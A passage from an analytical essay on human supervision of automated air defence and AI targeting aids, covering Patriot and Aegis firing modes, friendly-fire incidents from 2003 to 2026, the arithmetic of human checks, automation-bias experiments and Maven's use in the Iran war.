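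Workload is the main consideration in ranking threats and assigning weapons. If an officer needs 15 seconds to consider each pairing of weapon and target, assigning weapons to 20 aircraft takes five minutes. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, although the missiles flew themselves and people gave only high-level instructions. Studies of air traffic control found a similar limit. A sensible compromise is to have the computer suggest every pairing and the officer change the doubtful ones.

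An error in assigning a weapon to a target can harm people on the ground. On 9 March 2026 a Patriot air-defence system was involved in intercepting an Iranian drone over a residential area of Bahrain, as the country's government later acknowledged to Landay, Pell and El Dahan (2026). Bahrain had reported 32 injured civilians. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated interceptor had passed over the damaged neighbourhood. Identifying the target correctly does not prevent such harm, so a computer that pairs weapons with targets also needs limits, set by people beforehand, on where an interception may take place.

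A system can wait for a person's consent before firing at aircraft, but a missile leaves time for a veto at most, so requiring careful consent would often prevent the system from firing at all. People make the more important decisions earlier, when they choose which part of the sky to defend, which speeds and heights the system should treat as a missile's, and when to switch automatic fire on or off. None of these decisions is among the seven functions, although they determine how several of those functions work.

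### Why a more reliable machine does not settle the matter

Suppose a computer estimates the probability q that an approaching track is hostile. Let H be the number of people who will die if a hostile track gets through, and F the number who will die if the defenders shoot down a friendly one. Counting lives alone, and assuming that every shot and every attack succeeds, the defenders should fire if

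qH > (1 − q)F

which is the same as

q > F / (F + H)

Suppose a track could be either an attack that would kill 28 people in a barracks, as at Dhahran, or a fighter with a crew of two. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths if the probability of an attack is above 2/30, or about 7 per cent. If the track could be an airliner with 290 people aboard instead of a fighter, that threshold rises to 290/318, or about 91 per cent. At a 50 per cent probability of an attack, the defenders should therefore fire in the first situation but not in the second.

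A better computer would estimate q more accurately, but it would not settle how to weigh the lives of a friendly aircrew against those of people in a barracks, or who has the right to decide. Any automatic mode contains a threshold that reflects such a judgment, even if nobody has written it down. A threshold that is suitable when no friendly aircraft are flying may be reckless a week later, when some are.

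Reliability also affects how well people handle the machine's errors. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on a simulated command-and-control task, in which more reliable automation did more damage when it failed. A crew that sees an error every hour learns to look for the next one, but if errors come once a year, few people on duty will ever have dealt with one.

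### What remains for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave the same people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operators get little practice because the machine usually works, but they have to take over in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and wondered where the next generation would learn those skills.

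Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can compensate for a fault and so hide it until it is too late to act. A tracking program, for instance, may fill gaps in the radar data with predicted positions, so the display looks normal while the radar is failing. She therefore wanted machines to fail obviously, although engineers usually admire systems that degrade gracefully.

Regular simulator sessions maintain some skills, but they can't include faults that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where the plan relies on people stepping in, such as when an officer has to judge an aircraft whose identity is uncertain. It is weaker for tasks like identifying a missile in 0.2 seconds, which people will never take over, so losing that skill does no harm.

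Sidney Dekker and David Woods took the criticism further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). The title refers to Fitts's list, with "MABA" short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They objected to the assumption that a machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. If a computer starts to label aircraft, officers take on new tasks. They have to judge when to trust the labels, keep track of the computer's settings, and work out why it has changed a track's label. A method that divides up the existing tasks will leave these out. Dekker and Woods preferred to ask how people and machines can work well together.

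They aimed this criticism at levels of automation as well as at Fitts's list. The two sides are closer than their papers suggest, since Parasuraman and colleagues had already written that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and had made its effects on people the first test of any design. But a designer who uses the four-stage model has to predict those effects before the system exists, and the model gives limited help with that. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. A table of levels is best treated as a guess to test with real crews. Hawley and colleagues recommend planning for a period of debugging in the field, when users find out what an automated system can really do.

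*Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014), by Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, sets out more practical requirements. Each person or machine must be capable of every function it receives, and of all of them together. The division must require only a reasonable amount of teamwork, suit the changing pace of the work, and result from deliberate design. Chapanis's leftover functions can easily fail the last requirement, because nobody chose them to make up a job.

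Feigh and Pritchett's most important point for command and control concerns authority and responsibility. If a machine has the authority to perform a function but a person remains responsible for the outcome, the person has to monitor the machine. Monitoring is extra work, and it is pointless unless the person has enough information, time and power to change the result. A person responsible for an outcome therefore needs authority over what produces it. In the missile column of the table above, the officer on duty has a brief veto over firing and no influence on the label. By this standard, the officer can't reasonably bear sole responsibility for a mistaken shot, because whoever set the conditions for automatic fire had much more authority over that shot.

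### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose placing human authority at that earlier point. Debates about autonomous weapons have long centred on "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real influence over each use of force. Hepworth and colleagues argue that this idea assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to treat a capable machine somewhat as a commander treats a subordinate unit.

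Hepworth and colleagues take as their model mission command, a philosophy that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. The commander states the purpose of an operation, its method and the desired end state, which together form the intent, and sets constraints and an acceptable level of risk. Subordinates then decide how to achieve the intent. The paper also draws on Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, and control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. Under meaningful human command, people would still set the intent, and machines would do more of the execution.

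Having people make decisions in advance and leaving the machine to carry them out reduces the need for constant monitoring. It also allows the machine to continue if the enemy jams its radio link. Automatic missile defence already works largely this way.

However, mission command works because subordinates share their commander's understanding of the problem, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet some of its principles only in some contexts. An intent is also a very short specification. "Protect the carrier from missiles" doesn't mention the carrier's own aircraft returning to land. A human subordinate would normally fill that gap without being told, as would the refrigerator supplier in Smith's example. A commander who sets the intent has authority over the purpose of an engagement but little over a wrong label on one track, and friendly-fire deaths often start with such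 an error.

### The modes of Patriot and Aegis

Existing air-defence weapons let their users choose how to divide the work between operator and computer. Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, which is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless an operator vetoes its decision, which is level 6. According to Cummings and colleagues, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto.

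The crew in the battery's control van switches the system to automatic mode, but does so under orders. A senior commander sets the rules for identifying and engaging targets across the region, and the battalion headquarters passes on more specific instructions. The decision to use automatic mode may therefore reflect what a headquarters expects the enemy to do that week as much as what the crew can see.

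Aegis, which combines radars, computers and missiles on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, has more settings. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four in *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, people direct most steps of an engagement. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate progressively more of the process, but a person still has to fire. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself at any track that meets stored conditions, and people can only stop it. The Navy calls these conditions doctrine, and they can include a track's speed, height, range and direction. The captain is responsible for approving them, and the crew can block all firing with a key-operated switch. Peter Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) gives a different list of four modes: semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty, the last for a ship whose crew can no longer fight.

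A captain can use doctrine to give the ship authority over one kind of target and keep authority over others. For example, a rule might permit automatic fire at very fast, low objects heading straight for the ship, while all other targets require a human decision. This resembles the table of levels above, with a separate column for each threat. The captain is therefore writing part of the specification, possibly at sea and in a hurry.

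Researchers call such switching adaptive automation, and in one experiment that Hawley and colleagues cite, it led to better performance than a fixed division of functions. But when a quiet watch suddenly turns into a raid, the crew has to decide whether to change modes just when it has the least attention to spare. Letting the computer change modes would solve that problem but might leave the crew unsure whether it or the computer controlled the next shot.

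### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 days. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British military inquiry, Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew checked it with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded radio challenge, and got no coded reply. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

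Two days later an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was aiming at the aircraft, and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In Scharre's account, a false track of a ballistic missile had appeared, and the battalion told the battery to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers was enough to fire the missiles.

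Cummings and colleagues attribute the friendly-fire incidents to problems in automatic mode, an explanation that fits the F/A-18 much better than the Tornado. In the British account, people launched the missile that hit the Tornado after doing the check available to them. The decisive mistake was in identifying the aircraft, and requiring the crew's consent to fire gave them no new evidence about whether it was labeled correctly. Changing only the firing function's level of automation might have saved the F/A-18, but probably not the Tornado.

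Patriot radars close to one another were known to be able to produce ghost targets on each other's screens. Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to both rule out a ghost and check whether a real track is friendly. Yet a US Army briefing they quote described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It praised the system's defence against missiles and identified three main weaknesses. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly. Air-defence units had not shared enough information for each to know where friendly aircraft were. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war they were in.

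The task force's figures show how poorly Patriot's automatic mode suited a sky full of friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries in the region, radars had millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft. If each opportunity carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error, one million opportunities would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one such error, and three million would give 95 per cent. Even a very reliable machine could therefore be too dangerous to leave in automatic mode under those conditions. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

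John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for years, thought that control alone would not be enough. Automation had turned the crews from operators into supervisors, and the Army had not prepared them for the change. In a 2005 report, he and his colleagues cite the official boards of inquiry, which criticised training practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Trainees learned facts about air defence in class, then learned in a simulator which buttons to press, but they got little practice at working out from the situation what to do.

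A crew trained that way can follow a rule such as "if this symbol appears, fire" almost as mechanically as the computer does. Having that crew approve every launch would satisfy a requirement for human consent without adding much judgment. Hawley and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios, detailed feedback and enough time to develop expertise, all of which cost more than changing modes. Their case is persuasive, though it rests mainly on the inquiries and on research in other fields. They present no trial in which retrained crews caught errors that ordinary crews missed.

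### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit its target, whose two crew members ejected just in time and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Air Force Times (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

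A few hours after the carrier group struck the Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen, they answered with drones and anti-ship missiles, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Link 16, a data network that shows ships and aircraft each other's positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had been out for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment failed intermittently. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that a radar aircraft overhead had problems too.

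As a result, the returning jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". The crew in the combat information centre took them for anti-ship missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the captain decided to shoot.

Patriot's computer gave its crew a wrong label for the Tornado, whereas the Gettysburg's equipment gave no useful label and people supplied the wrong one. "Unknown" was a fair description of a track with so little data behind it, and a reason to find out more. But the people on watch did not know that IFF was failing. Air Force Times quotes investigators as saying they had an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The lack of a friendly reply makes an aircraft suspicious when IFF works,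 but means almost nothing when it doesn't. A prominent warning that IFF was faulty, of the kind Bainbridge wanted, might have helped the crew more than a better label.

As Fitts's list would suggest, the Navy had left identification and the decision to fire to people, but it had not given them what they needed to do either well. The Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defence, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning that day's strike. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group as contributing causes. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

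Investigators blamed the captain's decision but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed the captain in January 2025. It also found that the IFF problem affected other ships, and TWZ reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, along with 15 training initiatives. Feigh and Pritchett's requirement helps to explain why both the corrections and the training were necessary. The captain had full authority to fire or hold fire, but a captain can't use that authority well without knowing which of the ship's instruments to believe.

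### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States began operations against Iran on 28 February 2026 and lost three F-15E fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait on 2 March. All six crew members survived. The American military initially said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets, which suggested ground-launched missiles. By the next day, people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

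A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that to prevent this, a pilot is supposed to challenge the other aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, fly close enough to identify it by eye. Even an aircraft with its transponder off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. If the early suspicion is right, a procedure whose last step relied on human sight and judgment failed for three aircraft in one morning. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before.

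On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. The military's preliminary explanation is "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft shortly after Iranian drone and missile launches (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The military is still investigating and has not said what kind of aircraft the other one was or how much of the targeting was automatic. It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

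Friendly fire caused a large share of the few crewed combat jet losses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged, most of them drones. Five were crewed fighters and attack jets that came down in flight. Friendly fire brought down three of the five, or four of six if the F-16 is counted.

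Nobody has publicly linked any of the four to an automatic firing mode, so they are weak evidence against automation. They do count against the assumption that identification is safe as long as people do it. A fair comparison with Patriot would need counts of how often pilots and batteries each encountered friendly aircraft and correctly held fire, which the armed forces have not published for this war.

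## Does a human check make the whole more reliable?

A common safeguard against a machine's mistakes is a human check, in which a person must approve an output, or can veto it, before it takes effect. The check can introduce errors as well as catch them, because the person may overrule a correct output.

### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose a program labels 1,000 tracks as friendly or hostile and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. An officer reviews every label and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct ones. The officer catches half of the program's errors when there is plenty of time, but only a tenth in the rush of a raid.

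| | Program alone | Officer with time | Officer in a raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's errors that remain | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Correct labels wrongly overridden | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Total errors | 50 | 44 | 64 |
| Error rate | 5% | 4.4% | 6.4% |

During the raid, the officer removes five errors and adds 19, so the pair does worse than the program alone. In general, if e is the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the officer catches and w the share of correct labels that the officer wrongly overrides, then

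error rate of the pair = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

and the check reduces errors only if

c > w(1 − e)/e

In this example, the officer has to catch more than 38 per cent of the program's errors for the check to reduce the total. If engineers improved the program until only 1 per cent of its labels were wrong, but the officer still overrode 2 per cent of the correct ones, even catching all 10 errors would not make up for the roughly 20 new ones. A previously useful check would then do harm unless the officer also became more reluctant to override the program.

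The calculation assumes that there are only two labels, so changing a wrong one always makes it right. It also assumes that the officer reviews every track in time and that every error matters equally. The last assumption is the least realistic for weapons.

Suppose that the program recommends shots, 5 per cent of them at friendly aircraft, and the officer can only veto. Each correct shot that the officer vetoes lets through an attack that kills 28 people, as at Dhahran. If the friendly aircraft are airliners carrying 290 people, the check saves lives on balance as long as the officer vetoes at least about 4 per cent of the wrong shots. If they are fighters with a crew of two, more people die with the check than without it, even if the officer vetoes every wrong shot.

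The officer also needs some way to tell wrong labels from right ones. Someone who overrides 2 per cent of labels at random corrects 2 per cent of the errors but also overturns 2 per cent of the correct labels, so the error rate rises from 5 to 6.8 per cent. Independent information might come from another sensor, a radio call or knowledge of the day's flying programme. The officers who dismissed NORAD's false alerts had data straight from the sensors to compare with their displays. An officer who sees only the program's label, or a summary written by the same program, has very little to check it against.

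### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, lowers the share of errors that people catch. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, even when that person formally has the last word. In a 2004 paper on decision aids for time-critical work, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued that once a computer has offered a solution, people tend to disregard contrary information or not look for it, and that time pressure can make this worse.

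Some people never look at the evidence against the machine's answer, while others see it and follow the machine anyway. Displaying that evidence prominently could help the first group but would do little for the second.

Psychologists separate errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Requiring a person to approve the system's actions guards only against errors of commission. The Patriot crew at Dhahran had nothing to approve or veto, because the system never presented the Scud as a target.

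Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, leads people to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it, so they override a larger share of its correct outputs. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

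### Experiments with imperfect aids

In a 2007 command-and-control experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 people use an automated aid to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some versions of the aid only organised the relevant information, and others recommended a decision. The aid was right in either 60 or 80 per cent of cases.

When the aid was right, people decided faster than without it. When the aid that was 80 per cent reliable was wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised information did. With the aid that was 60 per cent reliable, both reduced accuracy. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee perfect recommendations to provide information support instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data. The study had only 18 participants, but a larger body of work supports the same conclusion.

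Pooled results from 18 experiments show that as machines took over more of the task, performance improved while the machines worked but got worse after they broke down. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for normal performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared machines that analyse information with machines that choose an action.

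An officer who approves recommended targets is on the wrong side of that boundary, because the machine has already selected them. The pooled figures come mostly from students, and the −0.90 rests on only a few experiments. The figures also concern complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. A wrong label on a working screen may be harder to deal with, because the officer gets no sign that the machine has failed.

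Also in 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies of machines that diagnose or warn. They estimated that an aid has to be right about 70 per cent of the time to be worth using, because below that people did worse with it than without it. Researchers in this field use "reliability" to mean the share of correct outputs, which is narrower than the engineers' definition because it has no time interval. The 70 per cent figure is an average over many tasks, not a standard for buying equipment, and an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time is of little use to an officer who is right 95 per cent of the time without it.

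Wickens and Dixon compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Judging a human check also requires comparing the pair with the machine alone, and that comparison is often less favourable to the pair. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of pilots who watch for conflicting traffic alongside an automatic alert, reports that when the machine is better than the person, the pair beats the person alone but does worse than the person would by relying completely on the machine. People therefore rely too little on good machines, but they also rely too much on poor ones, continuing to depend on aids that are right less than about 75 per cent of the time.

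The kind of error matters as well as the number. In several experiments, frequent false alarms made people less willing to respond to an alarm, while frequent misses made them watch the raw data more closely and neglect their other tasks. A crew whose identification program produces as many false alarms as real ones may therefore start to dismiss the real ones.

How busy people are can affect their use of automation more than how much they trust it. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, varied people's workload and their trust in the automation in a simulated command-and-control task. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but the results suggest that a heavy workload weakened this link. Earlier experiments that Daly describes found that people used automation more as it became harder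 to verify unreliable information. A crew warned that an enemy may have tampered with its data may therefore become more suspicious but still act the same way during a raid.

### Cadets, soldiers and the public

Surveys provide much larger samples. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants decided whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did 23 per cent of the time.

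The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, the estimate for those with the most background is based on few people, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

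Changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The researchers also randomized whether the advice was right, so participants had no track record to judge how much to rely on it.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group did so 9 per cent of the time. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8 per cent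 of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the aid as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the 45 per cent seems to include rounds in which the correct advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, which is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519).

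The cadets' training may not explain their results, because people were not assigned to West Point at random and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

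*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments produced strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people feared. The aversion was greatest where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

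This doesn't contradict the West Point results. Identifying an aircraft from the shape of its wings has one right answer, whereas approving a strike also means judging whether the harm to civilians is acceptable. An officer who refuses a strike on a correctly identified target may be distrusting good advice, or may be using the check as intended, to prevent unacceptable harm to civilians.

The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did, instead of relying on survey answers. The findings suggest that people may sometimes give an aid's data no consideration at all, contrary to what most researchers assume. If an officer ignores the data entirely, neither the officer nor the machine is checking the other.

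Surveys are good for isolating one influence at a time, because researchers can assign the advice at random and test thousands of people. For example, a survey can show that a description of past testing changes how cadets respond. Surveys are much less informative about a watch officer who is five hours into a shift, has seen the same system get it right thousands of times, and has six other tracks to handle. Survey participants also have no superior waiting for the answer and no risk that a mistake will kill someone.

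It isn't clear whether the surveys overstate or understate how much a real crew would defer to the machine. Long experience with a good machine probably makes people more deferential. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Fear of killing civilians could make a crew less deferential. The survey percentages are therefore poor estimates of c and w for such a crew.

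### Making the check better

One remedy is for the machine to show how confident it is in each output. Suppose the program in the first example marks 100 of its 1,000 labels as doubtful, and those 100 include 30 of its 50 errors. The officer reviews only these, catches half of the errors among them and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct labels. Together, the officer and the program then make about 36 errors, compared with 44 when the officer reviews everything, and the officer has ten times as long for each track. But the officer never sees the 20 unmarked errors, and the method fails if the program is confident about the wrong tracks, as it may be when an enemy does something new. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* calls for more research on graded alarms of this kind.

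Explanations are a less certain remedy. *Black Box Warfare* found that they reduced aversion to the advice and led people to evaluate it more thoughtfully. But being more willing to accept recommendations helps only if the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs in that research encouraged people to verify the output themselves.

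Training people on the machine's failures is promising, and some experiments have found that it changes how they use automation. But none of the 18 experiments in the pooled analysis included such training, so they can't show whether it would reduce the trade-off. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from education, but for the reasons above they don't establish one.

A human check can most clearly help when the officer has a second source of information. Suppose the program gets 5 per cent of tracks wrong and an independent sensor gets 10 per cent wrong. Out of 1,000 tracks, the two will disagree on 140 and agree on 860, of which only about five will be wrong. The officer can leave the 860 alone and concentrate on the 140. An officer who resolves 80 per cent of the disagreements correctly reduces the total from 50 errors to 33, even though the sensor is less accurate than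 the program.

The officer's check improves reliability only if the officer settles more than 68 per cent of the disagreements correctly, which is the share that always siding with the program would get right. The sources also have to fail for different reasons. Two programs that read the same faulty radar will give the same wrong label, and the officer will see no disagreement to investigate.

More time would help too, but a fast aid tends to fill the time it saves with more recommendations to review. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that decision-support systems may affect warfare in two main ways, by increasing the scale and speed of attack and by influencing how people respond to recommendations. An officer with an hour to review 20 targets has three minutes for each, but only 18 seconds if the aid proposes 200. Commanders can prevent this by limiting the number of recommendations per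 reviewer, but they give up some of the speed they bought the aid for.

Whatever the remedy, the armed forces would have to test the crew and the machine together, which takes more trials than testing the machine alone. In 1,000 trials with a program that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the crew has only 50 errors to catch. If it catches 25, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 64 per cent. The check in the first example needed a rate of 38 per cent to be of any use, so even this many trials might not show whether the crew meets that threshold. Testers can plant extra errors to get a better estimate, but a crew that sees many errors becomes more alert, so the test may overstate its catch rate in normal use, when errors are rarer.

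### When the check takes too long

Defenders of automatic fire reply that people make mistakes too, and that in a missile attack a slow check can kill the people it was supposed to protect. The arithmetic supports them where time is very short. In the first example, the officer with time to study the tracks raised the number of correct results from 950 to 956. If the system waits for approval and more than six of those 956 decisions come too late, the check has done more harm than good. Hurrying the officer doesn't help, because the catch rate then falls towards that of the officer in a raid.

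A system that fires unless someone vetoes the shot avoids that delay. But an officer who is still undecided when the time runs out has not checked anything, and the record will show "no veto", just as it would if the officer had studied the track and agreed.

The argument for speed is much weaker when a crew can wait two minutes for a radio call before firing. It is also much weaker for nuclear warning, where a mistaken response could start the war the system is meant to prevent.

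A person too slow to stop the first wrong shot may still be able to stop the second. If a program has misidentified one returning fighter as a missile, it may well do the same with the next, which could be a minute behind. A minute is long enough for an officer to switch off automatic fire, if someone can quickly find out what the first shot hit.

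## How reliable are the AI decision aids in use today?

Most AI decision aids are used minutes or hours before anyone fires, so in principle people have more time to check their output than a missile crew does. The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). No single figure could measure Maven's reliability, because it does several jobs and some of them have no right answer to score against.

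### What Maven does

Maven combines information on enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It then helps find the friendly unit best placed to strike a target. It also drafts courses of action, which are outline plans that include the direction of attack and the munitions to use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran this way, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officers plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

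AI decision aids include image-recognition models, which search images for vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain, and programs that search text and intercepted messages. They also include large language models, which produce text in reply to written instructions and can draft briefings and reports. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics should name the particular system they mean, because an objection to one kind often doesn't apply to another. Reliability should also be judged separately for each kind, because an image-recognition model may overlook a tank, whereas a language model may put an invented fact into a well-written report.

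In the Iran campaign, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Claude helped generate and prioritise targets, although The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not create targets directly. In May, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Each of those models needs its own tests.

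### Which outputs have a right answer

| Output | What testers can score | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| An object found in an image | Whether a tank is really there | Very little |
| A building labelled as a military site | Who uses it now, if someone finds out | How much military use makes it a target |
| A match of weapon and target | Whether the weapon is available and can arrive in time | Whether to spend it on this target |
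| A ranking of targets | Whether it follows the commander's stated priorities | Whether those priorities serve the aim of the war |
| A course of action | Whether it breaks a known limit, such as fuel or range | Whether it is a good plan |
| A written summary | Whether each statement matches the documents | Whether it leaves out something important |

Testers can calculate a failure rate for anything in the middle column. For the right-hand column they have to ask experts, who may disagree, and count how often the experts approve.

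It is hard to score how accurately a program labels buildings, because buildings change use. If a school moves into a former barracks after a satellite has photographed it, the label "barracks" becomes wrong even though the program has not changed. Testers who check the label against the same outdated file will mark it as correct.

### Finding objects

The best-known recognition figures for Maven were reported in 2024 by Katrina Manson in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven closer to 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's rate could fall to about 30 per cent. Image recognition has advanced since then, so these figures are not a reliable guide to the software used in 2026.

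A buyer who knew only the 60 per cent figure would have expected twice as many correct identifications in snow as the system delivered.

### Drafting plans

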